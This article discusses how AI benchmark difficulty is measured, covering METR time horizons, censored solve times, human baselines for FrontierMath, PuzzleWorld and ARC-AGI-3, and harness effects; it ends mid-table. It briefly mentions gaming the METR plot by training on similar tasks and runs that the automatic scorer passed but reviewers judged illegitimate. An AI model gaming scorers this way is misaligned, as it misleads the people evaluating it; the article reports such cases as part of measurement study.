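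If a model's failure rate is constant throughout a task, the task length it can manage 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it can manage half the time. METR found a larger gap, with the 80% length four to six times shorter than the 50% length. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve. Its shape parameter equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if failures become rarer as a task goes on. The fitted value was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

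That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, because Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose a model has a half-life of ten minutes on hard tasks and one hour on easy tasks, and half of the tasks are hard. It then completes 2% of the hard one-hour tasks and 50% of the easy ones, or 26% overall. The squaring rule predicts that it will complete 7% of two-hour tasks, but it actually completes 13%, nearly all of them easy. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

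The time a human needs to solve a task is also an uneven measure of how many steps it takes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks get steadily harder for AI as human time increases, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where they hardly get harder.

Experiments that control the steps directly are more informative. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first total right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. A constant accuracy per step would have to be about 0.95 or lower to produce that result, so the models must have become less accurate along the way.

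This was partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, later answers got worse, even in very large models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 steps.

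A model can become less accurate when it has more to do at once, even if the tasks are unrelated. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) combined several questions in one prompt, using only questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it was given ten graduate-level science questions together. The open models reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. The typical trend implies that each of ten questions gets about 29% of its usual reasoning, and the questions that needed the most reasoning were affected most. Testing a model on thirty steps separately would therefore probably overestimate its chance of completing them together.

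### When errors are linked

The model also assumes that successes and failures are independent. Nguyen and Fithian checked this for repeated runs of the same AI on the same METR task. If the runs were independent, with success rates set by the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Some tasks suit a particular AI and others don't, so an AI that has failed a task once will probably fail it again.

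This makes retries less useful than the formula predicts. Suppose a model always gets a step right on 60% of puzzles and never on the rest. A second try leaves its success rate at 60%, but the formula gives 84%.

Links between the steps of one puzzle have the opposite effect. If the model gets all five steps right on 60% of puzzles and none right on the rest, it solves 60% of the puzzles rather than the 8% the formula gives. The simple model can therefore underestimate how often chains succeed and overestimate how often second attempts do.

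### Unequal steps and the first insight

Steps also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens in a model's output carry most of the risk of error. If every token instead had the same 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers would be free of errors, and that share would keep shrinking as answers got longer. If m of the n tokens are key, with error rate a, and the others have a much lower error rate b, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − a)ᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. A long answer can then be reliable if it has few key tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) similarly found that a few types of error caused most of the decline on longer reasoning problems.

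For a given average success rate per step, a chain is harder to complete when some steps are much harder than others. Five steps that each succeed 83% of the time give a 39% chance of completing the chain. Four steps at 99% and one at 19% have the same average but give only an 18% chance, and perfecting the four easy steps would raise that by less than a percentage point.

PuzzleWorld's puzzles seem to be uneven in this way. Their solutions average 5.4 steps, but Li and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.24 between the number of steps and rated difficulty, which means step count accounts for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation may understate the effect of length, because there are only three difficulty levels, Puzzled Pint's editors remove the extremes, and annotators could reasonably divide the same solution into more or fewer steps. Even so, puzzles with long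 solutions are often no harder than puzzles with short ones.

This would make sense if the hardest part is usually the first step, working out what kind of puzzle it is. Suppose a solver has a 20% chance of succeeding at that step and a 95% chance at each later one. They would solve 16% of five-step puzzles and 13% of ten-step puzzles, so doubling the length makes little difference. Doubling the chance of success at the first step would double both figures.

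The results for o3 support this explanation. It solved about 14% of PuzzleWorld, but on most puzzles it didn't get even one of the annotated steps right, so it usually failed before the length of the chain could matter. If all the steps were equally hard, a 14% solve rate would imply a chance of about 0.70 at each, and o3 would have got the first step right on about 70% of the puzzles.

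## Solve time as a measure of difficulty

The number of steps is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, so descriptions of very hard benchmarks more often use time, as in "takes skilled teams hours or days". That phrase can refer to the length of the event, the clock time a team spends on one puzzle, the person-hours it spends, or the time taken by only the teams that succeeded. For a single puzzle hunt, these figures can differ by a factor of 50 or more.

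### Event length, clock time and person-hours

Solve time here means the clock time from opening a puzzle to entering a correct answer. Person-hours are the solve time multiplied by the number of people working. The winners of the 2026 Mystery Hunt solved about 230 puzzles in about 50 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the team had 50 people who all worked throughout, with four people on each puzzle:

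| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Length of the event | 50 hours |
| Average gap between one solved puzzle and the next | 13 minutes |
| Person-hours per puzzle | 10.9 |
| Solve time per puzzle | 2.7 hours |

The team works on about a dozen puzzles at once, so it finishes one every 13 minutes even though each takes nearly three hours. Real figures would be lower because people sleep, though one of the winners told The Tech that working overnight had been integral to the win.

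METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't count work that many people could split between them as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, for example, is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A puzzle hunt can partly be split up this way, but its metapuzzles depend on the answers to other puzzles.

Puzzled Pint is at the other end of the range. Scale Labs says a set has about seven puzzles, so the two hours allowed for beginners, who are also eating, drinking and talking, come to about 17 minutes per puzzle. For a team of four, that is a little over one person-hour. In PuzzleWorld's human tests, Li and colleagues gave each participant an hour per puzzle, which is more than three times as long but about the same number of person-hours.

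About 80% of EnigmaEval comes from Puzzled Pint and the other events in the benchmark's normal group, so "hours or days" describes the hard fifth better than the rest. Even for the hard fifth, the phrase can mislead because it may not refer to a single puzzle. Experienced solvers may spend several days on the Labor Day Extravaganza, but in that time they work through a whole set of puzzles and a metapuzzle. For FrontierMath, the hours or days do refer to a single problem, but they are expert judgements rather than measured times.

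Even an accurate solve time can be hard to interpret. For the crossword that stumped Will's team at the 2026 Mystery Hunt, the website would have recorded more than a day between opening the puzzle and answering it, but the team had other puzzles to work on in the meantime. Person-hours are also an imperfect measure, because they include duplicated work. If six people each spend an hour filling in their own copy of the same grid, the total rises by six person-hours, though the puzzle is no harder.

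### Teams that never finish

Quoted solve times usually come from teams that succeeded. The time a team spends before giving up is also useful, because it gives a lower bound on that team's solve time. Statisticians call this a censored time, and leaving it out makes a puzzle look easier than it is.

Suppose ten teams try a puzzle for up to eight hours. Four solve it, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours, and the other six run out of time. The solvers' average is 3 hours, but that is not a typical solve time, because more than half of the teams needed over eight hours.

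A simple way to include the failures is to assume that every team has the same constant chance of solving the puzzle in each hour, whatever it has tried so far. The best estimate of that rate is the number of solves divided by the total time all the teams spent. The four teams that solved the puzzle spent 12 hours in total and the six that failed spent 8 hours each, which makes 60 team-hours. Four solves in 60 team-hours gives an estimated mean solve time of 15 hours, five times the solvers' average of 3 hours.

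If the hourly rate is λ, the likelihood of a solve at time t is λe^(−λt), and the probability that a team is still stuck after eight hours is e^(−8λ). The product for all ten teams is λ⁴e^(−60λ), which is greatest when λ = 4/60, giving a mean of 15 hours. Half of the teams would finish within about 10.4 hours (15 × ln 2). The median is lower than the mean because a few very slow teams raise the mean.

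The estimate fits the data reasonably well, as a mean of 15 hours implies that 41% of teams would finish within eight hours and 40% did. But it is based on only four solves, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, from about 6 to 55 hours. The constant rate is also a strong assumption. If the six stuck teams were all following a false trail and would never have left it, the true mean would be infinite. Without the assumption, the results show only that the median for these ten teams is above eight hours.

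The solvers' average also depends heavily on when the organisers stop the clock. If they had stopped it after two and a half hours, only the first two teams would have finished, and the solvers' average would have dropped to 1.5 hours. The estimate that includes the failures would have been 23 team-hours divided by two solves, or 11.5 hours, which is much closer to the original 15.

Ignoring failures can even rank puzzles in the wrong order. Suppose one team solves a second puzzle in an hour, through a lucky guess about the method, while the other nine each work on it for eight hours and fail. The average solve time among solvers is 1 hour, so the puzzle appears three times as easy as the first. With the failures included, the estimate is 73 hours.

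Most of the times from real hunts have this problem. The fastest team at the 2026 Mystery Hunt took 50 hours, and only 15 of about 280 teams finished. The other 95% or so would have needed more time than they had, but how much more is unknown. Similarly, a participant's failure under PuzzleWorld's one-hour limit shows only that the puzzle would have taken that person more than an hour. Backsolved puzzles need the same treatment, because the team stopped working on them before solving them directly.

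### How METR turns human time into a score

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI ability by how long tasks take humans. It uses software tasks instead of puzzles, but the same problems apply, and METR has published enough data for others to check how much they matter.

METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity as they attempt its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. For the four solvers in the example above, this is the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 3 × 6, or about 2.4 hours. A very slow solver raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average.

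The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes people time t, the curve gives the AI's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are chosen to fit that AI's results. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the AI would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

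A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Many readers mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. When an AI completes a task, it is typically several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

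METR's estimates rose quickly from 2025 to early 2026:

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The later figures are very uncertain. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses.

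When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest models (METR, 2026). In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Requiring greater reliability shortens the horizon considerably. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about an hour and a half for 80%. The report judged that the companies' internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more for 50% and three to four hours for 80%.

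The 12-hour figure no longer describes the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement.

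### How far off the human times could be

METR's human times leave out failed attempts, as does the solvers' average in the ten-team example. The omission could be large. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper, used 558 human attempts at its longer tasks, of which only 286 succeeded.

In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If someone quits because the pay isn't worth it, their attempt tells us little about how long the task takes. But METR concedes that treating failures as censored times would increase the estimated task times, and therefore the AI horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

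Human solve times contain random error. In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate, and 80% of those fall within a factor of four. If the estimates for FrontierMath are about as accurate, a problem rated at one day's work could easily take a quarter of a day or four days.

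These errors inflate difficulty at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for more difficulty than it overcame. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Combining this with ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts would leave the horizons roughly unchanged, but both corrections are too uncertain to rely on that result.

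The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitted curve has to slope gently to account for those failures, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. With the easy failures removed, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

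A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models' horizons then fell. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. When METR later left out the publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work. If so, the drop shows how much a horizon depends on the mix of tasks.

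Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scorer had passed to be illegitimate.

METR's defenders reply that the trend matters more than any single time horizon. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argued that the case for exponential progress rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other datasets. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer, doesn't accept the other datasets as independent evidence. In a comment for Transformer, he objects that many of their human times are also annotators' guesses, and that AI companies train heavily for all of these tests.

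Witkin's criticism of the replications is reasonable, but the past trend in METR's own data is hard to dismiss. Its tasks run from seconds to many hours, so errors of a factor of two or three in their length have a limited effect on the slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time, roughly 200 days since 2019, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong.

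Projecting the trend forward is much less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the data and finds that they are similar for past dates but give very different forecasts.

Readers of a puzzle benchmark want to know whether a puzzle takes people one hour or ten, so a reliable trend is of little use to them. METR has found this kind of figure the hardest to determine, even after more than 2,500 hours of timed human work.

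### Whose time, and at what success rate?

Solve time also depends on who is solving. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. The AI's results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense, because neither the AI nor the contractors already knew the code. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

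Puzzle hunts have a similar divide. A veteran who has seen hundreds of extractions knows which methods to try, and may take minutes over something that takes a newcomer all evening. Even a carefully measured solve time is therefore incomplete without a description of the solvers.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to METR's fixed 50% standard for another reason, which is that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. It argues for comparing models with human success rates at each task length instead, and finds that models are approaching human level faster on this measure. METR has generally played down its data on human reliability because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

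In the original paper, people succeeded in only 51% of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a model that succeeded half the time would have been about level with them. But if many of those people gave up out of boredom, their success rate understates what they could do. Paying people more for their attempts would help to show whether it does, but it would be expensive.

### Does human time predict what models fail?

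On METR's tasks, the time people take is a strong overall predictor of whether AI models succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the average success rate of all the models tested (an R² of 0.80 to 0.83).

That figure is high partly because the tasks vary so much in length. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds, and the longest takes 30 hours. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would distinguish between those two. Puzzles in a benchmark mostly take between several minutes and several hours, and human time is usually a weaker predictor over a narrower range.

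This happens in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. They conclude that a rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Nguyen and Fithian's result is an example of this, although they also find that human time measures difficulty well over most of METR's range.

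The relationship between human solve time and AI success is sometimes much weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found little correlation, one by METR on questions about videos and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of paid work. Even within software, OpenAI found that the prices of real freelance programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and METR said in its January note that it had no explanation for the result.

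Even where longer tasks are harder for models, tasks that take people the same time can be much harder in one field than in another. In its January note, METR reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. A model that could manage an hour of programming might therefore have managed only about a minute of clicking through windows. The same problem could affect puzzle hunts, which mix text, pictures and layouts, often in the same puzzle.

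In its original paper, METR also found that models did worse on less structured tasks than on more structured tasks of the same length, for example when the situation changed while they were working. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. One extrapolation put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, so that estimate would be about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratio to 33.

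A factor of 33 is still large, but not all of it is evidence against METR's measurements. The extrapolation converts scores on an index of many benchmarks into time horizons, so an error in the conversion would add to the gap. Naam's addendum responds to readers who raised a similar objection. METR has also never suggested that its tidy, automatically scored tasks represent all of a company's work.

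PuzzleWorld has a smaller example of difficulty differing between people and models. OpenAI's o3 solved 15% of the puzzles with text but only 9% of those with pictures. People who were interested in puzzle hunts, or had been to one or two, solved 44% of each kind. ARC-AGI-3's designers sought out this kind of mismatch.

Human time can also overstate how hard a puzzle is for a model. Two hunt puzzles might each take a team four hours for different reasons. In one, the method is obvious, but there are 200 trivia clues to look up. In the other, the team solves the clues in ten minutes and spends the rest of the time working out what to do with the answers. A model with a good memory and a search engine might finish the trivia puzzle in minutes and make no progress on the other.

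## Comparing human teams and models on equal terms

A more direct way to compare people and models is to give both the same problems and count how many each group gets right. Researchers call the people's score a human baseline. It describes one group working under one set of conditions, so a reader needs to know who took part, how many worked together, how long they had, what tools they could use, how many guesses they got and what reward they were offered.

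Benchmark reports often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit.

The choice of people alone can change what "human level" means. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample covering all ages and states of health would include babies and people with cognitive decline, so AI could match it more easily than a sample of healthy, educated adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Such a sample is sensible for testing everyday abilities, but nearly everyone in it would score zero on FrontierMath.

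*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI plans research experiments, uses a much more demanding standard. Its organisers recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject first. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the AI being tested, and the best attempt became the baseline. These conditions are unusually equal, but the best of two or more experts is better than a typical expert, so an AI could fall short of this baseline and still match the average expert.

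The human baselines for FrontierMath, PuzzleWorld and ARC-AGI-3 differ in almost every respect:

| | FrontierMath contest | PuzzleWorld | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists | 9 novices and 9 enthusiasts | 486 members of the public |
| Group size | Teams of four or five | Alone | Alone |
| Time | 4.5 hours for 23 problems | 1 hour per puzzle | About 20 minutes per game, 30 at most |
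| Tools | Internet and programming, no generative AI | Not stated | None |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | One per game, with restarts of a level |
| Reward | $150, or team prizes of up to $1,000 | Not stated | $115–140, plus $5 per game solved |

### The FrontierMath contest

In 2025 Epoch AI invited about forty people to MIT to compete in eight teams against OpenAI's o4-mini on its medium reasoning setting, the leading AI on FrontierMath at the time. The participants were undergraduates with strong competition records and people who had, or were working towards, a graduate degree in mathematics.

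Each team solved three to six of the 23 problems (13% to 26%), and the average was 19%. The model, o4-mini, solved five (22%). Between them, the teams solved eight different problems (35%), including all five that o4-mini solved.

By these figures, o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem. With only 23 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 10% to 42%, which includes both the average team's 19% and the teams' combined 35%. Epoch AI reasonably called the model and the average team roughly level.

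The combined human score of 35% is harder to interpret because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight teams solved it. The model's 22% is a pass@1 score, the share of problems solved with one scored attempt at each. Comparing the two scores therefore gives people eight chances and the model one. For this reason, Epoch AI compared the human score to pass@8, where a model has eight attempts at each problem and needs only one to succeed.

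Counting a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it raises the human score more when the teams solve different problems. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight together would have solved about 81% of the problems (1 − 0.81⁸). They actually solved 35%, and the best team alone solved 26%. The other seven teams added only two problems to the best team's six, so the teams mostly solved the same ones.

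The combined score is still worth considering because the average understates what a team with specialists in every field could do. The harder problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four. Epoch AI put human performance on the contest between the two figures, at about 20–30%.

Some of the rules favoured the human teams. Seven of the problems were general ones that a strong undergraduate could follow, and the organisers matched the other sixteen to the expertise of the specialists taking part. They did this because they wanted to compare reasoning, and models already know far more mathematics than any one person. On the full benchmark, where a problem can come from almost any field, the same teams would have had to skip more problems.

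The time limit probably held the human teams back. Participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours in total, or about an hour per problem if no two people worked on the same one. Epoch AI thought the teams might have done substantially better with more time.

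The prizes were also based on a slightly different score from the published one. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each of the five subject areas in which they solved at least one problem. A team trying to win could sensibly skip an easy problem to work on a hard one, which might gain it points but lower its percentage.

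### Why the baseline moved to 30–52%

The contest had a higher share of hard problems than FrontierMath as a whole, so Epoch AI estimated what the teams would have scored on the full benchmark. It weighted the teams' scores on each difficulty tier by that tier's share of the full set. The last column shows how many percentage points each contest problem is worth after weighting. Before weighting, every problem was worth 4.3 points.

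| Tier | Contest problems | Share of contest | Share of full benchmark | New value of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 |

The average team's score rose from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI took its suggested human baseline of "30–50%" for FrontierMath from the two higher figures.

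The same method gives o4-mini 37%, but its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. Epoch AI noticed this gap and doubted the adjustment, suggesting that the contest's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than typical ones. If the human figures are too high in the same proportion, they would be about 15–27% on the full benchmark instead of 30–52%.

The small number of problems makes this worse, because three Tier 2 problems determine 40% of the result. The published percentages imply that o4-mini solved two of those three. If it had solved only one, its contest score would have dropped from 22% to 17%, but its reweighted score from 37% to about 23%.

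The contest is best read as a record of one month in 2025, when a leading model performed about as well as a team of able mathematicians working under time pressure. Epoch AI expected AI to clearly pass the 30–50% range by the end of that year, and frontier models have since scored far above it.

### Novices, enthusiasts and assumed experts

PuzzleWorld's human test was smaller, and its participants worked alone. Li and colleagues recruited nine novices, who had never taken part in a puzzle hunt, and nine enthusiasts, who were interested in hunts or had been to one or two. All were of high-school or college age. Each tried four puzzles from a 5% sample of the benchmark, so each group made 36 attempts. The novices succeeded in 5 and the enthusiasts in 16.

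The models, all from 2024 and 2025, attempted the full set. Stepwise accuracy, in the last column, is how far a response gets through the annotated solution, as a share of its steps.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Stepwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| o3 | 14.2% | 39.8% |
| Novices | 13.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.5% | 24.6% |
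| Grok 4 | 3.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 22.1% |

With 36 attempts, a 95% interval is roughly 6–29% for the novices and 30–60% for the enthusiasts. These intervals are too narrow because they assume the attempts are independent, when only nine people made them. One very good enthusiast could account for four of the sixteen solves.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 18% is well inside the novices' interval and well below the enthusiasts'. The data therefore support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the best model they tested was about level with novices and clearly behind enthusiasts. The data don't support finer comparisons, and the near-tie between o3 and the novices is partly luck.

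The novices and o3 solved about the same share of puzzles, but o3 got credit for far more of the steps. It may have got further on the puzzles it didn't finish, and it may also have written more down. The models had instructions to write out a step-by-step solution, while the people wrote a paragraph or so of explanation. The automatic judge can only credit a step that appears in the response, so someone who did a step in their head without writing it down could lose credit. Li and colleagues used the same judge for people and models, but that doesn't remove this difference.

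The models also started with more help. Their prompt included a long list of tips that Li and colleagues adapted from EnigmaEval. The list includes advice to reread the title and flavour text, instructions for indexing into a word and turning numbers into letters, and a note that a phrase like "in the dark" may hint at braille. The paper mentions no such list for the human participants. A novice who had read the list would already know several of the tricks that distinguish an enthusiast, so testing a few novices with it and a few without would be a simple and useful check.

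PuzzleWorld's results also list a score of 100% for human experts, which Li and colleagues assumed without testing any experts. They based this on records of Puzzled Pint events in Bangalore and Syracuse, New York, from January 2023 to June 2025, where the top teams consistently solved all five puzzles within one to two hours.

Those are records of teams, and a team can have a nearly perfect record even if the experts on it would fail quite often on their own. If each of four people had an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of them would succeed 97% of the time, and the team would finish all five puzzles on about 88% of evenings. Real teammates tend to get stuck on the same things, which lowers these figures, though helping one another raises them.

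Looking only at top teams is also a problem, because teams get to the top by finishing every puzzle. If teams typically had an 80% chance of solving each puzzle, about a third would still finish all five on any given night. This is less of a worry if "consistently" means that the same few teams finished month after month. The records also cover at most 30 monthly events, or about 150 of the benchmark's 667 puzzles.

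Experts are surely much better than enthusiasts at puzzles written for beginners, and a good team may score close to 100%. But that estimate should be labeled if it appears in the same table as measured scores. Giving the same 5% sample to a dozen veteran solvers, each working alone for an hour, would settle how well experts do.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The ARC Prize Foundation tested people on a much larger scale. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. They had no special training, and no one saw the same game twice. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

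About ten people tried each game, and the foundation revised or dropped any game that fewer than two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule. The claim resembles the combined score in the FrontierMath contest, because a game counts as solved if anyone solved it.

Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of plays and solves for each of the 25 public games, which add up to 145 solves in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did.

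The two-person rule also lets through games that most people can't finish. If one person in five can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%. "Easy for humans" therefore means that at least some ordinary people can solve any given game at first sight. That is still a striking contrast with the models of March 2026, the best of which scored 0.5%.

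### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a player solves a game, by counting actions such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and an AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)². An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A player who doesn't finish a level scores zero for it. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15.

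A low score can therefore mean different things. An AI that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores higher, at 6/15, or 40%.

At first, h was the number of actions the second-best person took on each level. ARC Prize changed this to the median person's count in 2026, after nearly a million scored plays of the public games. Those plays had shown that on at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution. Someone who happened to choose well set a standard that others couldn't reach however well they reasoned.

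For example, suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 41 and 60 actions, and an AI takes 30. Under the old rule, h was 24, so the AI would have scored 64%. Under the new rule, h is 30 and it scores 100%. The foundation also raised the maximum score on a single level from 100% to 115%, so that good play on one level can make up for a slip on another. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

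The median covers only people who finished the level, so it sets a higher standard than a typical player would meet. On a hard game, the baseline for the last level may come from two people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

The payment probably led testers to use more actions, since they earned $5 for finishing a game however many they took. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason before each one for as long as its budget allows without lowering its score, whereas the testers were under time pressure.

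### One model, two scores

To take a test like this, a model also needs software around it, called a harness, which sets its tools, memory and number of steps. The harness made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written alongside them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

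OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both harnesses on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but must show to the companies' systems during testing. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports the scores and costs for every reasoning setting in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

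| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
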